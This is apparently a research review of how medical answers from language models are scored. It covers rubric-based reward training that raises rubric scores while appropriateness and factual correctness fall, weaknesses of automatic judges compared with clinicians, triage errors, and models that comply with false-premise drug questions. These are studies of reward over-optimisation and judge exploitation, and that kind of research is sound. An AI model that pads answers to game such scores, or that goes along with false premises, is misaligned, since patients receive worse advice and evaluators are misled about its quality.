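Long answers were more a symptom of the underlying problem than the cause of low appropriateness. When the researchers halved the limit on response length during training, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.

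The fall also appeared with GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, so the choice of judge doesn't explain it either. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7 for appropriateness and the trained one at 14.4. Both judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

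A judge from the same family as the training judge gave more favorable results than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although both applied the same criteria to the same answers. It found a coverage gain of 17.7 points, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 5.5, and an appropriateness loss of 8.2 points, compared with 28.1. This difference is a good reason to avoid testing a model with a judge closely related to the one used in training.

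A penalty for drifting from the starting model helped only by preventing most of the learning. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.04, appropriateness was 49.3, but coverage was just 28.4. Stopping early wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. In this experiment, the proxy and true quality may have risen together only briefly, if at all.

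#### A partial repair

The researchers then changed how the reward combined the criteria. They had a model sort each checklist's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go for care. An answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. In the fever example, advice about fluids could no longer make up for missing urgent advice in the same group. Each group also had a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that canceled its points.

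| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Grouped, reworded and with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is strong evidence that adding up separate points caused part of the damage. But the full method recovered only 38%. Points still add up across groups, and the answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well, so strict grouping may not be necessary.

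No clinicians rated the answers in this study, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians on HealthBench's criteria nearly as well as physicians agree with one another. An answer can also be inappropriate without being false, and one that buries an emergency referral under accurate advice would score badly. The fall from 54.1 to 26.0 therefore shows that the answers served patients worse by these criteria, but not that they contained more false claims.

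### More false claims at the same error rate

Mahmoud and colleagues did measure factual correctness. Their three-model panel compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

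| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the panel's scale, a 5 for factual correctness means one or two minor errors, and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims. The average score thus fell from about 5 to about 4.

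The share of claims that were false may hardly have changed. The researchers followed the same questions through training and checked whether answers that met more of the criteria for including content also made more claims. These answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but meeting more criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). FActScore could therefore stay the same while patients read more false statements.

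The rubrics help explain the result, because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 3.6% went to checking that the content was correct. Listing desirable facts is much easier than listing every possible falsehood. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and still earns full marks from a rubric that checks only the name of the capital. To prevent this, they have a model search for flawed answers that pass every criterion, then revise the rubric to catch them before training starts.

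Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to such gaps, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points. Both explanations are probably partly right. Changing only how the criteria were combined helped, so their wording can't be the whole explanation. But most of the loss remained, and adding a single criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, even though points were still added up.

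The decline in factual correctness should also be interpreted with some caution, because models rated the answers, the researchers trained only once in each setting, and the panel may have marked long answers down partly for their length. The decline was smaller on HealthBench questions, where factual correctness fell by 0.42 and the overall rating by 0.24.

### Combining several imperfect metrics

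If one training score has exploitable errors, combining several might help, since an answer would have to exploit errors in all of them. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tested this with two metrics on one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. One metric measures similarity of meaning between the summary and the source, and the other measures entailment. The researchers kept only the preference pairs that both metrics ranked the same way, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, and then trained with DPO.

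Four models improved on both kinds of text when scored with AlignScore and FactCC, two measures of consistency with the source that were not used in training. For LLaMA-3.2 3B on news, AlignScore rose from 86.1 to 88.7. Training that model on the similarity metric alone lowered the score to 85.0, so combining metrics helped. Discarding the disputed pairs helped less consistently, raising AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowering it in the other five.

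The second premise is only partly convincing here. AlignScore, like the entailment metric used in training, tests whether passages of the source entail the summary, so the two may make similar mistakes. ChatGPT, which differs more from the training metric, also rated more summaries as error-free after training. But it preferred the baseline's summaries for overall quality in seven of the eight cases. Ye and colleagues found that the preferred summaries had more detail, while their own models left out details that might be wrong.

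Trading away detail may be acceptable in a one-sentence summary, but the detail missing from an answer to a patient could be a warning. Summaries are also easier to check than medical answers because their accuracy is judged against the source document.

### Why some gains carried over and others reversed

The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain their results.

The reward is probably the most important difference. FactTune rewards the share of claims that have support, so a false claim lowers the score wherever it appears. The summed medical rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, so most false claims don't lower the score. OLAPH is closer to the rubrics, because it gives credit for each must-have statement and subtracts only when an answer contradicts a listed one. Its lists are much shorter, which leaves fewer easy points, and its word-overlap scores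 discourage very long answers. Still, its reward is similar enough to the rubrics that FactTune's success is only weak evidence that OLAPH's gains carry over to other measures.

The starting models also differed. OLAPH's worst models could barely answer a question before training, and FactTune's human check used a base model that had learned the task from its own unranked samples. Such models had a lot of room to improve and few strengths that training could damage. The two Qwen models in the rubric experiments could already hold a conversation, and their short, cautious answers scored fairly well on appropriateness. FactTune's small gains on a chat model fit this explanation. Models that patients use today are much more like the Qwen models in this respect.

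The amount of training also differed. OLAPH's first DPO round for BioMistral used 8,731 pairs. The main rubric experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored about 154,000 sampled answers and had no penalty for drift, so the model had far more opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the reward. In support of this explanation, Qwen3-4B's appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3 when the researchers had it imitate high-scoring responses that came with the rubric data. Selecting answers once by a summed score may therefore be fairly safe, even if training against that score for hundreds of steps is not. However, appropriateness may have risen simply because those responses were better than anything Qwen3-4B could write.

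Finally, FactTune's human raters counted wrong facts, whereas the physicians' criteria measured whether the answer suited the patient. A model could improve on the first test and get worse on the second. FactTune's answers might have become less appropriate without anyone noticing, and the answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* might have kept the same share of true claims.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training one instruction-tuned model on each kind of reward, with the same questions and the same number of sampled answers. Physicians who didn't know which model wrote each answer could then count the false claims and judge whether the advice suited the patient.

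## How often automatic judges get medical answers wrong

Jeong and colleagues published sample answers and their factuality scores from each stage of OLAPH's training. For the question about taking hydroxyzine with Zyrtec, Mistral 7B's answer after two rounds of training scored 100.0, the maximum. The answer misspells hydroxyzine as "hydroxyzin", "hydrozyzime", "hydroxyine" and "hydrozide", lists symptoms the drug treats and warns about an unrelated group of drugs. It never mentions Zyrtec or its active ingredient, cetirizine, so the patient doesn't learn whether to take the two drugs together.

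The question matters because the body converts hydroxyzine into cetirizine. Taking both combines two closely related antihistamines and makes drowsiness more likely. The untrained model had replied "Absolutely!" without mentioning this risk and scored −45.2. The reply was poor advice, but it was the only one of the three published answers that addressed the question.

The answer scored 100, so the classifier must have found every must-have statement in it and no contradictions. Questions in this set have only 2.4 must-haves on average. Perhaps none of the must-haves for this question concerned taking the two drugs together, in which case the list missed the main point. Otherwise, the classifier credited the answer with something it doesn't say. The misspellings don't lower the factuality score, because no statement is about spelling. They would slightly lower the word-overlap scores, but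 those have little influence on the composite score.

BioMistral's answer about the antidepressant Lexapro scored 88.92 after two rounds. According to the answer, the drug works through "increases in the level of shrill in the brain", where "shrill" should presumably be "serotonin", and prevents the breakdown of serotonin. Drugs of this type actually slow its reabsorption by nerve cells. Such errors lower the score only if they contradict a listed statement, so they have no effect if the list doesn't cover how the drug works.

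BioMistral's Lexapro answer also leaves out two important warnings. The first, which the K-QA doctors' answer mentions, is an FDA warning about suicidal thoughts in young people. The second is about consulting a healthcare provider before stopping the drug, and it is one of two must-have statements shown for this question in an illustration in the OLAPH paper. If the researchers scored BioMistral's answer against those two must-haves, an accurate judge could have given it 50 at most.

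When asked whether bulging eyes can be corrected, Self-BioRAG replied that surgery can correct them, then started again and gave much the same answer. The full response scored 82.0. Repetition doesn't lower the score, because the score depends on whether an answer contains each statement, not on how often. Repeating a statement in different words may even raise the score by giving the classifier another chance to find a match. Jeong and colleagues suspected the same of LLaMA2's scores, and they recommend checking any single automatic metric against another metric or a human evaluator.

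Some of these scores may be averages over several sampled answers rather than scores for the published text alone, because no list of up to 15 statements can produce exactly 88.92 or 82.0. Averaging would matter less for the hydroxyzine answer's score of 100, since an average can only be 100 if every answer scores 100.

### Random and systematic errors

A judge's random errors are as likely to favour one answer as another, while its systematic errors favour answers with a particular feature, such as repetition. Training can still work despite many random errors, but systematic errors teach the model to score higher by including the favoured feature.

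Suppose a model writes two answers to a question, each with ten claims, of which eight are true in the first answer and seven in the second. A checker judges each claim correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. That is about the accuracy of OLAPH's classifier on medical test pairs. On average, the checker marks 7.1 claims as true in the first answer (8 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.15) and 6.4 in the second. The average gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, while the standard deviation of each count is about 1.1.

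This checker ranks the two answers correctly 56% of the time, ranks them the wrong way round 22% of the time, and ties them otherwise. If a coin toss settles the ties, it is right about two times in three. If the developers discard ties, as Tian and colleagues did for FactTune, 72% of the remaining pairs are ranked correctly. Bigger differences are much easier to detect. If one answer had nine true claims and the other had five, the checker would correctly rank 98% of the untied pairs.

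Even 72% is good enough for training if the errors are random. Out of 1,000 untied pairs like the first, about 720 would favour the better answer and 280 the worse one. The 280 wrong pairs roughly cancel 280 of the correct ones, leaving about 440 that push the model towards accuracy. Training is slower than with a perfect checker but goes in the same direction.

If the checker also adds one point to the count for any answer that ends with a list of side effects, the worse answer wins 59% of the untied pairs in which only it has such a list. More pairs would not fix this, because each one would train the model to end with a list of side effects, which is one way over-optimisation can start.

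Two judges could each be right 85% of the time even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other keeps repeating the same one. Most studies that compare judges with clinicians report only overall agreement, so they can't fully show which kind of mistake a judge makes, which is what matters most for training.

### Agreement with clinicians

Doctors often disagree about medical answers, so a fair test of an automatic judge is whether it agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another.

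In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared language model judges with physicians on fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered 3,800 questions, and physicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians marked the answers to the same 200 questions, which gave 1,000 answers to compare. Nine language models then judged the answers by the same criteria.

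The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was nearly as good as a typical physician. Its agreement with the panel's majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.694, where 1 is perfect. Physicians averaged 0.709 when each was compared with the majority of the other nine. The raw agreement rates were 87.8% for Gemini and 88.3% for the physicians. Pairs of individual physicians agreed less, with an average kappa of 0.612.

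GPT-5.4 Mini came second to Gemini with a kappa of 0.616, and the two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, had kappas of 0.444 and 0.327. These low scores may be more relevant to developers than Gemini's, because training can require hundreds of thousands of judgments and developers often use small, cheap judges. Combining judges didn't help much. The best panel of five models had a kappa of 0.695, almost the same as Gemini alone, even though Philipp and colleagues chose the panel using the same questions they tested it on.

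OpenAI tested how well its HealthBench grader decides whether a response meets a criterion written by a physician. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 49 studies, reports the results as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706, and agreement among physicians ranged from 0.569 to 0.730. If half the criteria were met and errors were equally common in both directions, a macro F1 of 0.70 would mean 70% agreement. The grader is therefore about as reliable as a physician at this task, but physicians often disagree with each other about it.

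The evidence from Poland is less favourable. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and had six medical experts mark four language models' answers. After they removed unusable questions and one expert whose marking differed from the others', 743 judgments remained. The experts and the automatic judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with a kappa of 0.649. That is close to Gemini's result in the German study, but the Polish experts agreed with one another far better, with a kappa of 0.921.

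The Polish experts' agreement may be overstated, because it comes from only 15 shared questions and excludes the expert who disagreed most. The judge was also more lenient than the experts, accepting 270 answers where they accepted 220. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that an expert had rejected about 83 of the answers the judge accepted, or nearly a third, and had accepted about 33 of the answers it rejected.

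The table lists these results along with those from MedHELM, a collection of medical tests that used a panel of language models as the judge. The measures differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Task | Measure | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians and one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers to German exam questions | Cohen's kappa | 0.694 | 0.709 |
| Open answers to Polish exam questions | Kappa | 0.649 | 0.921 |
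| HealthBench criteria | Macro F1 | 0.572–0.706 | 0.569–0.730 |
| MedHELM responses | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), covers 134 studies. Thirteen of them reported how often the judge agreed with experts, with a median of 83% and a range of 66% to 96%. Ten reported Cohen's kappa, with a median of 0.78, higher than the best judge's result in the German study. Few of the 134 studies reported these figures, and researchers may be more likely to report them when their judge does well.

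Judges did best on narrow tasks with detailed rubrics. One judge agreed with experts 89% of the time when it checked 13,290 separate statements from summaries of hospital stays. Agreement was 73% on the quality of mental-health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective. The pattern was the same in the smaller review, where agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documents and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. This is encouraging for claim checking, which divides a long answer into many narrow decisions, as long as the claims are clear and the evidence is good.

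The way agreement is measured can change the result greatly. In one study in the larger review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. In another, raw agreement was 80% but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59, probably because one rating was much more common than the others.

An automatic judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other isn't necessarily as safe to train on as a panel of physicians. Physicians make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out when several of them mark each answer. A single judge that scores every answer repeats its own mistakes throughout training.

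### Faults that judges tend to overlook

The Polish study gives the best evidence of what these repeated mistakes might be. A senior physician reviewed cases in which an expert had disagreed with all seven AI judges in a different set, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 14 of the 71 usable cases, the answer contained the expected information but also an error in unnecessary extra material. All seven judges had accepted these 14 answers, which the experts had rejected.

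The judges also accepted answers with bad terminology. Fourteen answers used medical terms that don't exist, and 10 misspelled real ones. The experts rejected 12 of the first group and nine of the second, all of which the judges had accepted. OLAPH's hydroxyzine answer has similar faults, although a different kind of judge scored it. Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judges tended to check for overlap with the official answer and often missed errors outside it.

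That habit can also make a judge too strict. In 20 cases, the model's answer fitted the open-ended question but didn't match the official answer, usually because removing the multiple-choice options had made the question ambiguous. The experts accepted 19 of these answers, but the judges rejected them. Training on such verdicts would teach a model to guess the official answer.

These 71 cases can't show how common each problem is, because the researchers chose them for the disagreement. More than a third also involved the expert whose marking they had excluded from the main comparison. But the cases do show that using several judges doesn't always solve the problem, since all seven made the same choice each time. The judges were six proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic and one open model from OpenAI, so a more varied panel might have done better.

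Another result in the larger review suggests that judges have trouble with subtle errors. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators on ordinary medical concepts (kappa 0.78), but kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A judge that looks reliable on ordinary answers may therefore be much worse at catching the nearly correct claims that a trained model could produce.

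#### Missing information

Omissions appear to be even harder to detect. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could recognise incomplete answers to patients' questions. They used 1,281 HealthBench conversations and 540 answers from MedExpert, a collection on prenatal care and young adults' mental health in which clinicians had marked harmful omissions. The judges were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training.

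The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers using these scores, clinicians would have to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would save them almost no work.

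Judges often reached the same verdict as the clinician for a different reason. When both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission only 24.6% of the time, and their reasons were completely different in 30.2% of cases. In one example about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge marked the answer incomplete because it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions that make exercise unsafe. Training on this judge's scores could teach a model to add that advice but still omit the warning about falling weights.

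When judges called an incomplete answer complete, the most common reason was that they failed to detect the omission (49% to 77% of these errors, depending on the rubric). When they called a complete answer incomplete, 50% to 81% of the errors came from requiring information that the clinician considered inessential. A model trained on such judgments could learn to write longer answers without covering what matters most.

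Adding examples to the judges' instructions made them flag more answers as incomplete but didn't consistently improve how well they separated incomplete answers from complete ones. On HealthBench with a three-point scale, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

The HealthBench results have an important weakness, because DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 decide which answers met the clinicians' criteria. GPT-5 Mini also compared the judges' reasons with the clinicians'. But clinicians gave the MedExpert verdicts directly, and the judges did even worse on those.

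These judges had to work out what was missing, whereas OLAPH's classifier and most rubric judges have a list of required points. When the researchers gave the judges the clinicians' criteria for HealthBench, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The researchers excluded that figure from their conclusions because it mainly reflects the judges' agreement with GPT-4.1, which applied the same criteria. A judge would still probably do better with a good list than without one.

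#### Two other comparisons

Bokov, Panin and colleagues describe two more unfavourable studies in *AI CONSILIUM* (2026), which tests models' second opinions on difficult cases. Shi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from more than 400 physicians with those of matched AI evaluators on real patient cases from several medical centres. The two sets of ratings differed substantially. Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges helped little.

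These results are compatible with the high agreement in other studies, because a judge can be good at one criterion and bad at another. Bokov and colleagues therefore tuned their judge separately for each criterion, using physicians' ratings of 110 cases. A developer who trains on a combined score would also need to know how well the judge handles each part of it, because good judgments of completeness wouldn't compensate for poor judgments of safety.

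### Biases towards style and familiar answers

Some biases come from an answer's style. According to the larger review, judges sometimes reward fluent language despite factual errors, or mistake clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for expertise. In one study of clinical summaries, judges were poor at detecting hallucinations, and their scores sometimes tracked experts' ratings less closely than BERTScore did. Judges can also report flaws that an answer doesn't have.

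A judge that compares two answers side by side may be biased toward whichever comes first, but developers can check for this by swapping the order. OLAPH and FactTune avoid the problem by scoring each answer separately. A bias toward long answers is more serious, because a model can easily learn to write more.

Judges may also be biased toward their own answers. In the German study, five of the nine judges had also answered the questions. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of judges from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five accepted more of their own answers than the other judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B accepted 4.4 points fewer. Judges also accepted more answers from related models in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

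This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems, because the comparison doesn't subtract general leniency. A judge that is lenient with every answer would also be lenient with its own. Checking whether each judge is more lenient with its own answers than with all others could separate favouritism from general leniency.

Self-preference matters most when a judge compares different models, because it can make one company's model look better than another's. It matters less in training on preference pairs when both answers come from the same model, because any bias toward that model would help both. The bigger danger is that the judge and the model have learned the same false claim. The judge would then accept that claim in any answer, and might reject an answer that gets the fact right.

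Li and colleagues, in the review of 49 studies, recommend using a judge from a different model family for this reason. Only 13 of the 49 studies tested for any bias, including two that tested for self-preference and one that tested for a preference for long answers. Thirteen of the 49 involved no human experts. Only three used judges to train models, so most of the evidence comes from judges grading finished answers, where the model has no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

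### Failure to abstain

A judge could avoid some errors by abstaining when it can't assess an answer. Physicians in the German study abstained more often as questions got harder, with the median physician abstaining on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed most closely with the physicians, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% or less.

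The judges that abstained most were also the least accurate. Gemma 3 4B abstained on 6.4% of answers and Qwen3-4B on 4.2%. Abstaining is useful only if a judge does it on the answers it would probably get wrong, but neither model's abstention rate rose steadily with difficulty.

Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was overconfident. Judges were told to abstain if they lacked specialist expertise, and a language model may know more than an individual physician about fields outside that physician's specialty. However, it disagreed with the panel's majority on about one answer in eight without indicating doubt about any of them, and in training these verdicts would carry the same weight as the correct ones.

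Developers can partly make up for this by discarding pairs with similar scores. In the earlier example of answers with eight and seven true claims, keeping only pairs in which the checker's counts differed by at least three would raise the share of correct pairs from 72% to 84%, but only about 15% of the pairs would remain. This filtering removes many random errors but not systematic ones, because a judge that consistently overlooks a fault can score a bad answer well above a better one.

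## What a factuality score leaves out for a patient

Even if a judge labelled every claim correctly, its score would miss much of what makes an answer safe. Suppose two models tell an adult how to take paracetamol for back pain. Each answer makes ten claims, nine of them true, so both score 90%. One model wrongly writes that the drug first went on sale in the 1970s. The other writes that adults can take up to 8 grams a day, twice the usual maximum, which could cause fatal liver damage.

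Weighting claims by the harm they could do would give the two answers different scores. If a claim about the dose counted ten times as much as any other, and each answer made one such claim, the scores would be 95% and 47%. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the right ones depend on the patient.

Some evaluators count serious errors separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* does this for questions about breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* does it for depression in older people. Both also measure undertriage, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs.

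| Test | Model | Undertriage | Major safety errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems, 50 high-risk responses per model | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 14% |
| | Grok 4.1 | 22% | 22% |
| Late-life depression, 90 responses per model | ChatGPT | 10% | 6% |
| | Gemini | 16% | 10% |
| | Doubao | 22% | 17% |

One error changes a score in the breathing test by two points, so the ranking is rough. But 2026 models clearly still make serious errors, and an average over all claims would hide most of them.

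### Order, fit and wording

An answer can be entirely true and still be hard to act on, as when rubric training produced answers that buried emergency referrals. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy. The model advised sitting down, listed more than a dozen emergency signs and went through possible causes. It asked what it needed to know, such as whether the person could walk steadily, only after all this, and a dizzy reader might not read that far.

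Advice also has to fit the person. "Ibuprofen relieves back pain" is true but bad advice for someone who is 30 weeks pregnant or takes warfarin, a blood thinner. If the patient hasn't mentioned either, the model has to ask. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on cases in which patients reveal their symptoms in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did, even though the models had instructions to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The labels are open to some doubt because GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and classified the responses, and the human reviewers were a doctoral student and a medical trainee.

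Wording matters because many patients struggle with medical text. Hua and colleagues cite a national survey, published in 2006, in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The sample was small, but every lay rater was a university student or graduate, so patients with less education might find the answers even harder.

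A patient also needs to know how certain the advice is. If a rash turns out to be harmless, a checker may score "this rash is harmless" the same as "this rash is probably harmless, but see a doctor if it spreads". But only the second answer prepares the patient in case the model is wrong.

Finally, guidance changes over time and between countries, as the Saxenda labels show. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collects 32,155 clinical recommendations and lists the date, country and strength of each. A checker needs these details to distinguish current local advice from advice that is outdated or meant for another country.

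### From a model's knowledge to a person's decision

The best evidence that accurate models don't automatically help people comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

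When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

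The models' knowledge was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Second, people failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. People's final lists were only slightly better, at 39%. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

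An answer can be true given what the person typed and still not help them, and a factuality score would miss that. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The exact figures are out of date because the study tested 2024 models, and its participants weren't ill. But the study shows why newer models' better test scores aren't enough to show that people would do better with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on a scenario didn't predict real people's scores.

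In a Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that a better-organised conversation can help. They randomly assigned people preparing for a doctor's appointment to a plain chatbot or a structured one that asked about the visit, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions, so the model's medical knowledge was the same.

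Of the people who used the structured version, 73.8% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones, and found both versions similarly safe. However, the analysis included conversations from only 802 of the 5,960 people randomised, and feeling prepared isn't the same as getting better care. The clinicians' ratings also showed no significant correlation with the patients' ratings, so neither can be used in place of the other.

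Even accurate advice can push patients in a particular direction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomised chatbot access before more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so the effect on users was probably much larger.

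Less medication could be good for patients if doctors at the hospital overprescribe, or bad if patients missed drugs they needed. The researchers don't claim to know which. They found no sign of worse health in the short term, but patients with access to the chatbot reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. A claim checker could rate each of the chatbot's cautions as accurate without detecting that its answers as a whole lean toward caution.

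### Tests of urgent advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the chatbot had recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that patients could safely monitor at home. The researchers had written 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses.

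The 52% error rate comes from 64 responses to four cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The 52% therefore isn't an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

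The asthma responses still show how a model can know the relevant facts and make the wrong decision. In one, the model recognised a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then reasoned that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. A claim checker might have passed both medical observations.

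The researchers also found that one safeguard worked inconsistently. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the test itself caused many of the errors. The original instructions required models to answer with one of four letters and banned clarifying questions. The researchers gave the four emergency cases to six other leading models. The models undertriaged in 17% of responses with the original instructions, 50% when they received a natural message and answered in free text, and 21% when they received the same message but had to answer with a letter.

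All the free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to the emergency department. Many answers also told the patient to go straight to emergency care if certain signs were present. The safety of that advice depends on whether the patient can recognise the signs, which neither study tested. The replication didn't include ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in the researchers' region. Together, the studies are good evidence that a single undertriage rate means little unless the reader knows the test's format, but they don't show that the original errors were harmless.

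### False premises and deliberate pressure

Ordinary question sets mostly contain sensible questions, but patients sometimes ask questions that rest on a mistake, such as why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so any answer that explains why one is safer is false.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) made requests like this about 50 drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, although earlier tests had shown they could match the brand names to the generic names almost perfectly. Telling the models they could refuse, and reminding them to recall the facts first, raised the rate of correct refusals to 94% for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

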